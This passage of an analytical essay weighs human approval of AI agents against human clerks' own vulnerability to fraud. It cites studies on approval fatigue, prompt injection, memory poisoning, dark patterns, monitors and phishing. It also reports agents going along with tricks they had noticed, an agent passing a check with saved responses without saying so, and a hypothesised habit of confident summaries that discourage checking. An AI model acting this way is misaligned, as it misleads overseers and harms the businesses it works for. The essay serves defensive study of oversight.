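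Some of the other evidence for auto mode is weaker than it looks. In an outside test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the approver had almost nothing to stop. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and they may have used the two modes for different work.

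Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems. In an earlier post, it acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Fatigue should pass after a rest. Mitchell and colleagues make the more pessimistic argument that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents for long enough lose the abilities that supervision requires.

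Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* argues that when a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening. But the operator still has to step in when something unusual occurs, which is when practice matters most. For example, a clerk who matches every invoice herself might remember that a carton supplier has used the same bank for years, but she might not after a year of approving an AI agent's matches.

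Agents add a further difficulty, because the person supervising an agent is often also trying to get her own work done with it.

Training could make this worse. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident summary, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, agents will learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a possibility, not something they have observed.

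Much of the evidence that people lose skills comes from older kinds of automation and from people using chatbots. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The evidence about agents is mostly interviews and personal accounts. In one study, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

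These accounts describe the shortcuts people take, but they don't show that the same people used to be more careful. Anthropic's testers did refuse less often over time, but that was within a single session. It is plausible that supervisors become less careful over months of working with agents, but to establish this, researchers would have to test them before and after.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining many remedies. At the wholesaler, the main ones might work like this:

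- The clerk records her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that it can't influence her.
- Software checks whatever requires no judgement, and the agent presents related actions together so that the clerk can compare them.
- The company occasionally plants a known error, called a canary. If the clerk misses it, she gets a break or more training.
- The clerk processes some invoices without the agent, to maintain her skills.
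- Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- The reviewer knows the work, gains nothing from approving and has no target for the number of approvals.

Planted errors would also tell the company what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from the approval rate.

These remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how quickly someone approves requests is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

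They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise one action in a plan already under way.

### What people caught in experiments

Experiments on supervising agents are recent and mostly small. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with an agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. Although the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality, participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks (39%).

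The reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing it.

Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one alarming incident won't keep a reviewer alert for long.

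In the experiment, beginners caught 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so losing skill would probably make people worse supervisors. But participants who often delegated work to agents did about as well as those who rarely did, which counts slightly against the idea that using agents quickly erodes the skill.

Participants also caught a larger share of defects in the second half of the experiment (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They may just have become used to the tasks, but if the feedback helped, planted errors seem worth trying because they would give reviewers similar feedback.

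*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people with no software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 actions, or about eight seconds each.

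Some approvals may have been reasonable. In this group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. With these rules, they received about 11 requests instead of 18, but they approved two-thirds of the requests for actions that exceeded the task. They stopped only about 40% of these actions, including those their rules blocked automatically.

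Receiving fewer requests therefore didn't make these people more careful, though 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. Some of the group were also recruited later, so the comparison wasn't fully random. The wholesaler's short list of approvals wouldn't by itself make its clerk careful, but it might work better because she would have a set procedure for each request.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of automation bias. It reports three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that can operate a web browser. In the first study, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart, and one participant believed it although the cart in the browser held only two.

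Another task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find a child's price, so it estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of that process and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed. The researchers then built a new display around such a list. It helped participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

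Nobody in these experiments faced a deliberate manipulator. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer, because its web pages contained tricks such as pre-ticked boxes. Its 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, doing eight others.

People usually avoided more tricks when supervising Operator than when working alone. They avoided 80% of the pre-ticked boxes when supervising, compared with 33% alone. Some of this improvement came from Operator itself, and people were less aware of the tricks when supervising because they concentrated on the path the agent had taken. When a page disguised important information, supervisors avoided the trick only a third of the time. These percentages are rough because only about 11 people faced each trick in each condition.

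Reviewers can do much better when the danger is easy to see. In *VerificAgent* (2025), attackers tried 60 times to plant harmful rules in an agent's memory, and 13 of the rules got past two automatic checks. Human reviewers removed all 13. The rules were short and alarming, such as one telling the agent never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. The sample is also small enough that the true detection rate could be about 80%.

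This result gives some support to Foerster and colleagues' suggestion that people should review an agent's plans. A standing rule or a plan is easier to read at leisure than a series of requests that interrupt other work.

### Showing reviewers the evidence

Software might help reviewers by picking out the few decisions that deserve their attention. In interviews reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), four software practitioners considered agents transparent, three considered them partly or conditionally transparent, and six did not consider them transparent. Participants wanted a record of what the agent had done and clearer ways to limit the agent.

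*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to organise such a record. A program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model divides an agent's history into pieces of evidence, each linked to its source. It groups what the user demanded, what the agent did and what it reported, then connects related activities in a graph. A separate model, called the monitor, reads the organised evidence and lists the decisions a person should verify.

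In one test, the researchers took 100 real programming sessions in which the user had objected to a decision by the agent. They removed everything from the objection onwards and gave the rest to eight monitors. The graph helped all eight find relevant evidence more often. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 identified at least one correct piece of evidence in 60% of sessions with the graph and 48% without it. The best monitors reached 61%.

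Models also miss more in long records. Without the graph, three of the monitors found relevant evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions but 42% of the longest third.

The researchers also added their system to OpenAI's Codex for five research tasks. In one, the system found that a check on the connection to an outside service had passed using saved responses, without contacting the service. Codex hadn't reported this on its own.

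Sun and colleagues measured how well models found evidence, but not how well people used it. Better-organised evidence may not produce better decisions, since the display made Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants faster but not more accurate. A clerk might also stop checking anything the monitor hadn't listed, and even the best monitors found no relevant evidence in 39% of the sessions.

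### When review pays for itself

As at the refund desk, review is worth paying for only if it costs less than the losses it prevents. Suppose a company's agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, each error costs $2,000 and a reviewer catches 60% of them. Each review saves an average of 0.005 × $2,000 × 0.6 = $6. If the reviewer's time costs $2 per payment, the company gains an average of $4 per payment. If an error costs only $200, the review saves $0.60 and the company loses an average of $1.40 per payment.

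The assumption about the share caught matters a great deal. None of the experiments involved checking payments, but their detection rates give an idea of the range:

| Who reviewed | Share caught | Saving per review, with a $2,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 60% | $6.00 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' participants | 39% | $3.90 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | $1.36 |
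| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more requests | 5% | $0.50 |

If reviewing each payment costs $2, the reviewer has to catch at least 20% of the errors for the company to break even. A company could spend less on each review, but reviewers with less time will probably catch fewer errors.

The calculation works for accidental errors because they don't depend on what the company decides to check. An attacker can respond to that decision. If the company stops reviewing $200 payments, a thief who finds out could submit 50 false invoices for $200 each and take $10,000. The company couldn't have predicted this from its past error rate of 0.5%.

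An attacker can also lower the share that the reviewer catches. Someone who notices 60% of misread totals might notice hardly any well-made forgeries.

The value of catching an attack depends partly on what the company does next. Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each of a thief's forgeries, independent of the others. If the company only deletes the forgeries it catches, a thief who tries five times has about a 92% chance of getting at least one through. If the company freezes all the relevant payments after the first forgery it catches, the chance falls to 40%, because the thief's first attempt has to succeed.

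### What the reviewer can find out independently

Even a 40% chance is far too high for a change of bank details. Closer attention may not lower it much, because a clerk who sees only the agent's summary can't tell the carton forger's request from a real change of bank. A second clerk with the same summary couldn't either. The approval screen can also be misleading, because the agent or an attacker may influence what it shows.

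Reviewers can catch some errors by opening the original document. If the agent misreads a £124 electricity bill as £724, a clerk who opens the bill can see the right total. But opening the forged invoice wouldn't reveal the supplier's true account number, because the forger controls what the invoice says. Calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had adds independent information, as long as nobody has tampered with that number.

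Anthropic's automatic approver has some independence of this kind. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the outside text the agent has read. The explanations therefore can't mislead it, and instructions injected into the outside text can't reach it directly. The approver became worse at judging overeager actions when Anthropic let it see the explanations and outside text.

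But keeping misleading information from a reviewer doesn't supply the facts the reviewer needs. Anthropic acknowledges that the approver can't tell whether the agent found a job's ID in a search or made it up. Similarly, if the wholesaler's owner had asked the agent to keep suppliers' details up to date, the approver would see a permitted change to a supplier's record but couldn't tell whether the new account belonged to the carton firm.

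Its 89% success rate on dangerous commands is therefore of little use to the wholesaler in assessing payment fraud, because a forged account number looks like any other and isn't visibly dangerous the way a command to delete a database is.

Software can do some independent checks, such as comparing invoices with the warehouse's records, faster than a clerk can. A clerk's time is more useful where the company has no record to compare against, as with a supplier's new bank account.

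The company still has to make sure she phones the supplier. The software could block the change to the account until she enters the number she called and the name of the person who confirmed the details. A hurried clerk could invent the name, so the company could also occasionally send her a fake request to change the bank details, after arranging for the supplier to deny it. If she approves the request, the company will know that the check isn't working before a real forger exploits it.

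## How human workers judge the same situations

Thieves were sending clerks false bank details long before companies had AI agents. An agent that thieves can sometimes fool may still be an improvement if they would fool a clerk more often. The fair comparison is with the person who would otherwise open the email, who may be new to the job, in a hurry or covering for a colleague on holiday.

Researchers have measured how often lies work on employees and how often they work on AI agents, but the results are hard to compare because they mostly come from separate tests with different lies.

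### Why a restaurant worker doesn't hand over the till

In their *IEEE Spectrum* essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and fries. The customer then tells the worker to disregard earlier instructions and hand over the money in the till, which no sensible worker would do.

Schneier and Raghavan say that human workers have an instinct for what is normal and take extra care over anything that could cost a lot or that they can't undo. Workers remember who has treated them well and who has cheated them. A restaurant also trains its staff in procedures, including whom to ask when a request falls outside them.

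Human workers judge a request by what they see and hear, who is asking, and what someone in their job should do. If something feels wrong, they stop and reconsider, or ask their boss.

A clerk at the wholesaler could use the same defences against someone forging an email from the carton supplier. She may know that the supplier has used one bank for years, and that the woman who sends its invoices always mentions the weather. Her job is to pay the supplier's bills, and she doesn't have to follow its instructions. If the email seems odd, she can ask the colleague at the next desk.

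These defences sometimes fail. Schneier and Raghavan point out that successful con artists often work slowly and build a false context around the victim. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants pretending to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. Respect for authority normally helps people judge whose orders to follow, but this caller exploited it.

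### Which of these defences an agent could have

Schneier and Raghavan sort an agent's weaknesses by what it would take to fix them. They blame overconfidence and eagerness to please on how companies train models, and they see the lack of a habit of pausing as an engineering problem. They think resisting prompt injection will require a scientific advance, and they don't know whether such resistance is possible while trusted and untrusted text share one channel.

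For an accounts agent, the gaps might look like this:

| What helps a clerk | What an agent has | What could narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| She knows which words came from her employer | Labels within one stream of text | Software outside the model that keeps them apart |
| She remembers past dealings with the supplier | Whatever the program puts in the prompt | A supplier history that outsiders can't edit |
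| She knows what her job includes | Written instructions | Training and a narrower job |
| She pauses when something is odd | A tendency to carry on | Training, and software that holds unusual actions |
| She can ask a colleague | Only the tools its owner provides | A tool that sends questions to a person |
| She could lose her job | Nothing comparable | A named employee who answers for the agent |

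Only the first and last rows describe something today's agents lack because of how they are built. A company can supply much of the rest.

Schneier and Raghavan say that a model will make a decision where a worker would consult someone, and the agents that failed Postman's tests rarely asked for help. But in *SusBench*, a test of agents on shopping websites, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's agent frequently asked for confirmation. The researchers had to get another model to reply for the user, and it approved every request for permission, so asking gave the agent no protection.

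Schneier and Raghavan also call current models "far more gullible than people", but they support this with examples rather than a measured comparison. In one, a Taco Bell ordering system crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, which suggests poor common sense more than gullibility. They were also writing in January 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Their essay is more useful for explaining how people resist lies than for showing how often they succeed.

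They advise giving the agent a narrow job. They think an agent can have only two of speed, intelligence and security. For a restaurant, they would choose speed and security by training the agent on the language of food orders and having it refer everything else to a manager. The wholesaler's agent would pay matched invoices and pass any message about a bank account to a clerk.

### How often employees click

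Human workers are not especially hard to fool either. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American health-care organisation. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent its staff ten different fake phishing emails, usually one per person per month. Employees failed if they clicked the link.

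Click rates depended heavily on the email. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to the holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%. In the first month, 9.7% of staff failed, and by the eighth, 56% had failed at least once.

The average failure rate across all the emails was about 12.7%. If every employee had had the same independent chance of clicking each time, roughly 64% would have failed at least once. The actual share was lower, so some people must have been easier to fool than others. But more than half the staff clicked at least once, so a company couldn't solve the problem by moving a few careless employees to other work.

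Training helped very little. The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups: four saw some form of training after clicking, and the fifth saw an error page. The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. In any one month most people didn't click and so received no training, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click later, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

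Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found a similar result among 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm, whose work is closer to the wholesaler's. Training had no significant effect on how often they clicked on or reported fake phishing emails. They clicked on 7% of those that were easy to spot and 15% of those that were hard to spot.

Attackers can now use AI to write more convincing emails. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research, cites a click rate of up to 46.67% for phishing emails written by AI agents, which can first collect personal details about each target. That is about one and a half times the rate for the hospital's most effective email, but it is a maximum from a different experiment, so the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference. However, an agent can research thousands of people, which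 used to take a criminal's own time. Clerks may therefore be fooled more often, even as models get better at resisting attacks.

A click is also a much smaller mistake than a payment. The hospital's employees were opening a link about their holidays, and many would have stopped if the next page had asked for money. The wholesaler therefore can't use their failure rates to estimate how often a clerk would be tricked into changing a supplier's bank account.

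### When employees pay the wrong account

Crime reports show that clerks do make this more expensive mistake. In business email compromise, a thief poses as a supplier, manager or lawyer, often from a hacked email account, and gets the victim to send him money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, up from 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in 2024. Wire transfers made up most of this fraud, according to CyberScoop.

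The 2025 losses average about $123,000 per complaint. Some of the victims were individuals buying a house, and many companies probably never report their losses. The figures also don't include false requests that employees spotted and deleted, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. But they do show that human approval has not made this kind of theft rare.

One case shows how a fraudulent payment can get past staff and still fail. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri received an email that seemed to come from a property title company and sent more than $1.3 million to the account it named. The account belonged to another victim, whom scammers had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank knew about the freeze, so it asked the city's bank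 to check the payment instructions. The city's bank found that they were false and recalled the money.

The city's staff couldn't have known the history of that account, however good their judgement. The receiving bank could detect the fraud from a record of that history, which the thief couldn't alter, without having to judge the email.

The carton forger's request is hard for a clerk to judge for much the same reason. Suppose the forger has broken into the carton firm's mailbox and replies to a real conversation a few days before a real bill is due. The clerk recognises the sender, the amount is right, and updating suppliers' records is part of her job. The defences that protect the restaurant's till give her little reason to pause.

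An agent could also treat the email as genuine, so it needs the phone call to the supplier as much as the clerk does. The clerk's advantage is that she might phone even when no rule requires it, but $3 billion in losses suggests that companies shouldn't rely on this.

### People and agents facing the same tricks

The people and AI agents in these studies faced different tests, so comparing their failure rates is unfair, and it is easy to choose figures that favour either side. Claude Opus 5 followed 0.2% of the injected instructions in Anthropic's published results, while 30.8% of hospital staff clicked on the holiday email. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) puts people's usual failure rate in phishing simulations at 9% to 20%, and reports that email agents can fail more than 97% of the time under standing instructions that the researchers had chosen to make the agents fail.

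Guo and colleagues gave 29 people and five AI agents the same test, using 55 real consumer websites to which they had added manipulative designs, known as dark patterns. The people thought they were in a study of online shopping, and 25 of them believed the dark patterns came from the websites themselves. The table shows how often each group avoided five of the nine kinds of dark pattern.

| Trick | People | Range for the five agents |
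|---|---|---|
| Hidden costs or other information | 17.6% | 8.3–14.7% |
| Options already selected | 44.1% | 13.3–36.7% |
| Confusing wording | 46.7% | 34.1–52.3% |
| Advertisements disguised as buttons | 60.0% | 45.2–83.9% |
| Pop-up advertisements | 86.2% | 65.5–100% |
| All nine kinds | 67.5% | 62.4–68.3% |

The researchers detected no overall difference between people and agents. People did better than every agent at spotting hidden information and preselected options, but those gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The sample was small, and most participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online, so they weren't representative of office workers.

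In interviews, some participants said they had dealt with the tricks by reflex and barely read them. This complicates Schneier and Raghavan's account. People may well pause when something looks odd, but a ticked box on a checkout page and a well-forged invoice both look normal.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* also compared people with agents, and found that both often fell for the same tricks, but for different reasons. People relied on habit. Some, for example, agreed to register because so many websites demand it. Agents concentrated on finishing the task and sometimes went along with a trick they had recognised.

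When a website slipped an extra item into the shopping cart, 70% of people noticed and removed it. Agents in similar situations left the item there, even when their written reasoning showed that they had noticed it, because removing it wasn't part of the task. An accounts agent with this weakness might note in its log that a supplier's account number had changed, then pay the new account anyway. A company could partly correct for this by having software search the log for such notes before releasing a payment.

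Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither covered business operations such as paying suppliers. They don't support the idea that an ordinary person is much harder to manipulate than an agent, but they also don't show that a clerk and a current agent are equally vulnerable to a forged invoice.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) comes closer to payment fraud, but it has no matching figure for people. Human-written scams succeeded 84.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, a small model. The best set of AI-written scams succeeded 31.3% of the time. The AI-written ones often failed because they asked for too much too soon, for instance $30,000 at once when a better scam would have started with $50.

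The human-written scams worked more often when the attacker knew more than the victim and controlled how the victim could check the story. They succeeded 72.5% of the time at the easiest level and 94.9% at the hardest. A larger model would probably resist more of them, but an attacker who gives a phone number in his email and answers it himself could also fool a careful clerk.

### A hundred workers and a hundred copies

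Even if a clerk and an agent are equally likely to believe a forger, replacing many clerks with copies of one agent changes how losses occur.

Suppose a forger sends the same email to 100 workers, and each has an independent 5% chance of falling for it. On average, five will. The chance that more than ten will is about 1%, and the chance that all 100 will is effectively zero (0.05¹⁰⁰). Now suppose the forger sends it to 100 identical copies of an agent, and there is a 5% chance that the email exploits a weakness they all share. The average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 copies fail and a 95% chance that none do.

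If each failure costs £1,000, the average loss is £5,000 in both cases. With the workers, the company will rarely lose more than £10,000. With the agents, it will usually lose nothing, but it has a one in 20 chance of losing £100,000.

Variety is a disadvantage when the forger needs only one victim, perhaps to steal a password that opens the whole network. The chance that at least one of the 100 workers falls for the email is 99.4%, compared with 5% for the identical agents. The agents lose this advantage if the forger has already practised on his own copy of the agent.

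Workers who judge an email differently can also warn each other. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of the fake phishing campaigns, reports to the company came before clicks. A company that acts on the first report can delete the email from everyone else's mailbox. If 100 copies of an agent all treat the email as genuine, none of them will report it.

Copies of a real agent don't always fail together, because a model can respond differently each time it runs. The email that OpenAI described, which asked ChatGPT for an employee's details, worked in only half of the tests. Suppose one forged email in ten can fool an agent, and such an email fools each copy half the time. The average is again five failures per 100 copies, but nine emails in ten fool no copies and the tenth fools about 50. That is fewer than if all 100 copies failed together, but still far more than the number of failures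 among 100 independent workers on a bad day.

Human workers don't judge independently either, because they attend the same training, use the same procedures and worry about the same things. Thousands of people received each of the hospital's emails, so if the emails had been equally convincing, their failure rates would have varied by chance by well under one percentage point. The rates actually ranged from 1.8% to 30.8%, which shows that employees tended to react alike. Even so, more than two-thirds of those who received the most effective email didn't fall for it.

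The copies share the program that runs the model as well as the model itself. In Guo and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 avoided 83.9% of disguised advertisements in Anthropic's own program and 46.7% in another called Browser Use. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided 45.2% in Browser Use. These differences could be due to chance, but the researchers found a plausible cause in the agents' records. Browser Use sometimes drew a box around a fake button but not around the small word "Advertisement" above it, which could mislead any model that relied on the box.

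Copies of an agent also share standing instructions, so one badly worded sentence can make all of them too trusting. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* reports a 97% failure rate with instructions chosen to do harm. A company wouldn't adopt such instructions on purpose, but the result suggests that wording can matter a great deal.

A company could reduce the risk by using different models, programs and instructions for different copies. This would cost more to maintain and might reduce the risk less than expected, because attacks that work on one model often work on others.

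The wholesaler would lose little variety in judgment by replacing its one or two clerks. The danger is greater for a company with hundreds of staff, or for a software vendor whose customers could all receive the same forged invoice on the same morning.

### Correction, fatigue and responsibility

Once somebody finds a weakness shared by every copy of an agent, the vendor can update them all at once, whereas the hospital's training barely changed its employees' behaviour. The update may be slow to arrive, though. Salesforce, for example, took six weeks to tighten its agents' list of trusted addresses after researchers reported the flaw. An update can also introduce a new weakness into every copy.

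Agents don't get bored or tired, either. A clerk checking her 600th invoice of the month may be less careful than she was with her first. An agent can start fresh on each invoice, as long as its program doesn't fill the prompt with earlier work. OpenAI expects the best models to eventually resist manipulation better than people do. Together with steady attention, that would make a strong case for using agents in repetitive work.

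The clerk can question the job itself. If the owner's email account asks her to pay a consultant she has never heard of, she may wonder whether the owner really sent the message, or whether the consultant exists. An agent can do this too if its developers train it to, but it usually has less information to judge by, because it hasn't met the owner and won't see him in the corridor. But the managers who obeyed the false police officer show how far people will go when they think a request comes from someone in authority.

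A company can also hold a clerk responsible, but not an agent, and this gives the clerk a reason to be careful. The evidence that accountability prevents mistakes is modest. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study in which employees who were only warned about the consequences of failing future phishing tests did as well as those who were trained. Both groups improved slightly, perhaps because any message about phishing reminds people that it exists.

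Responsibility may matter more after a theft. A clerk who has paid £60,000 to a forger can explain what convinced her and will probably be suspicious of the next email about a bank account. The agent's log may show what it read, but the agent will stay as easy to fool until somebody changes the model, its instructions or the software around it.
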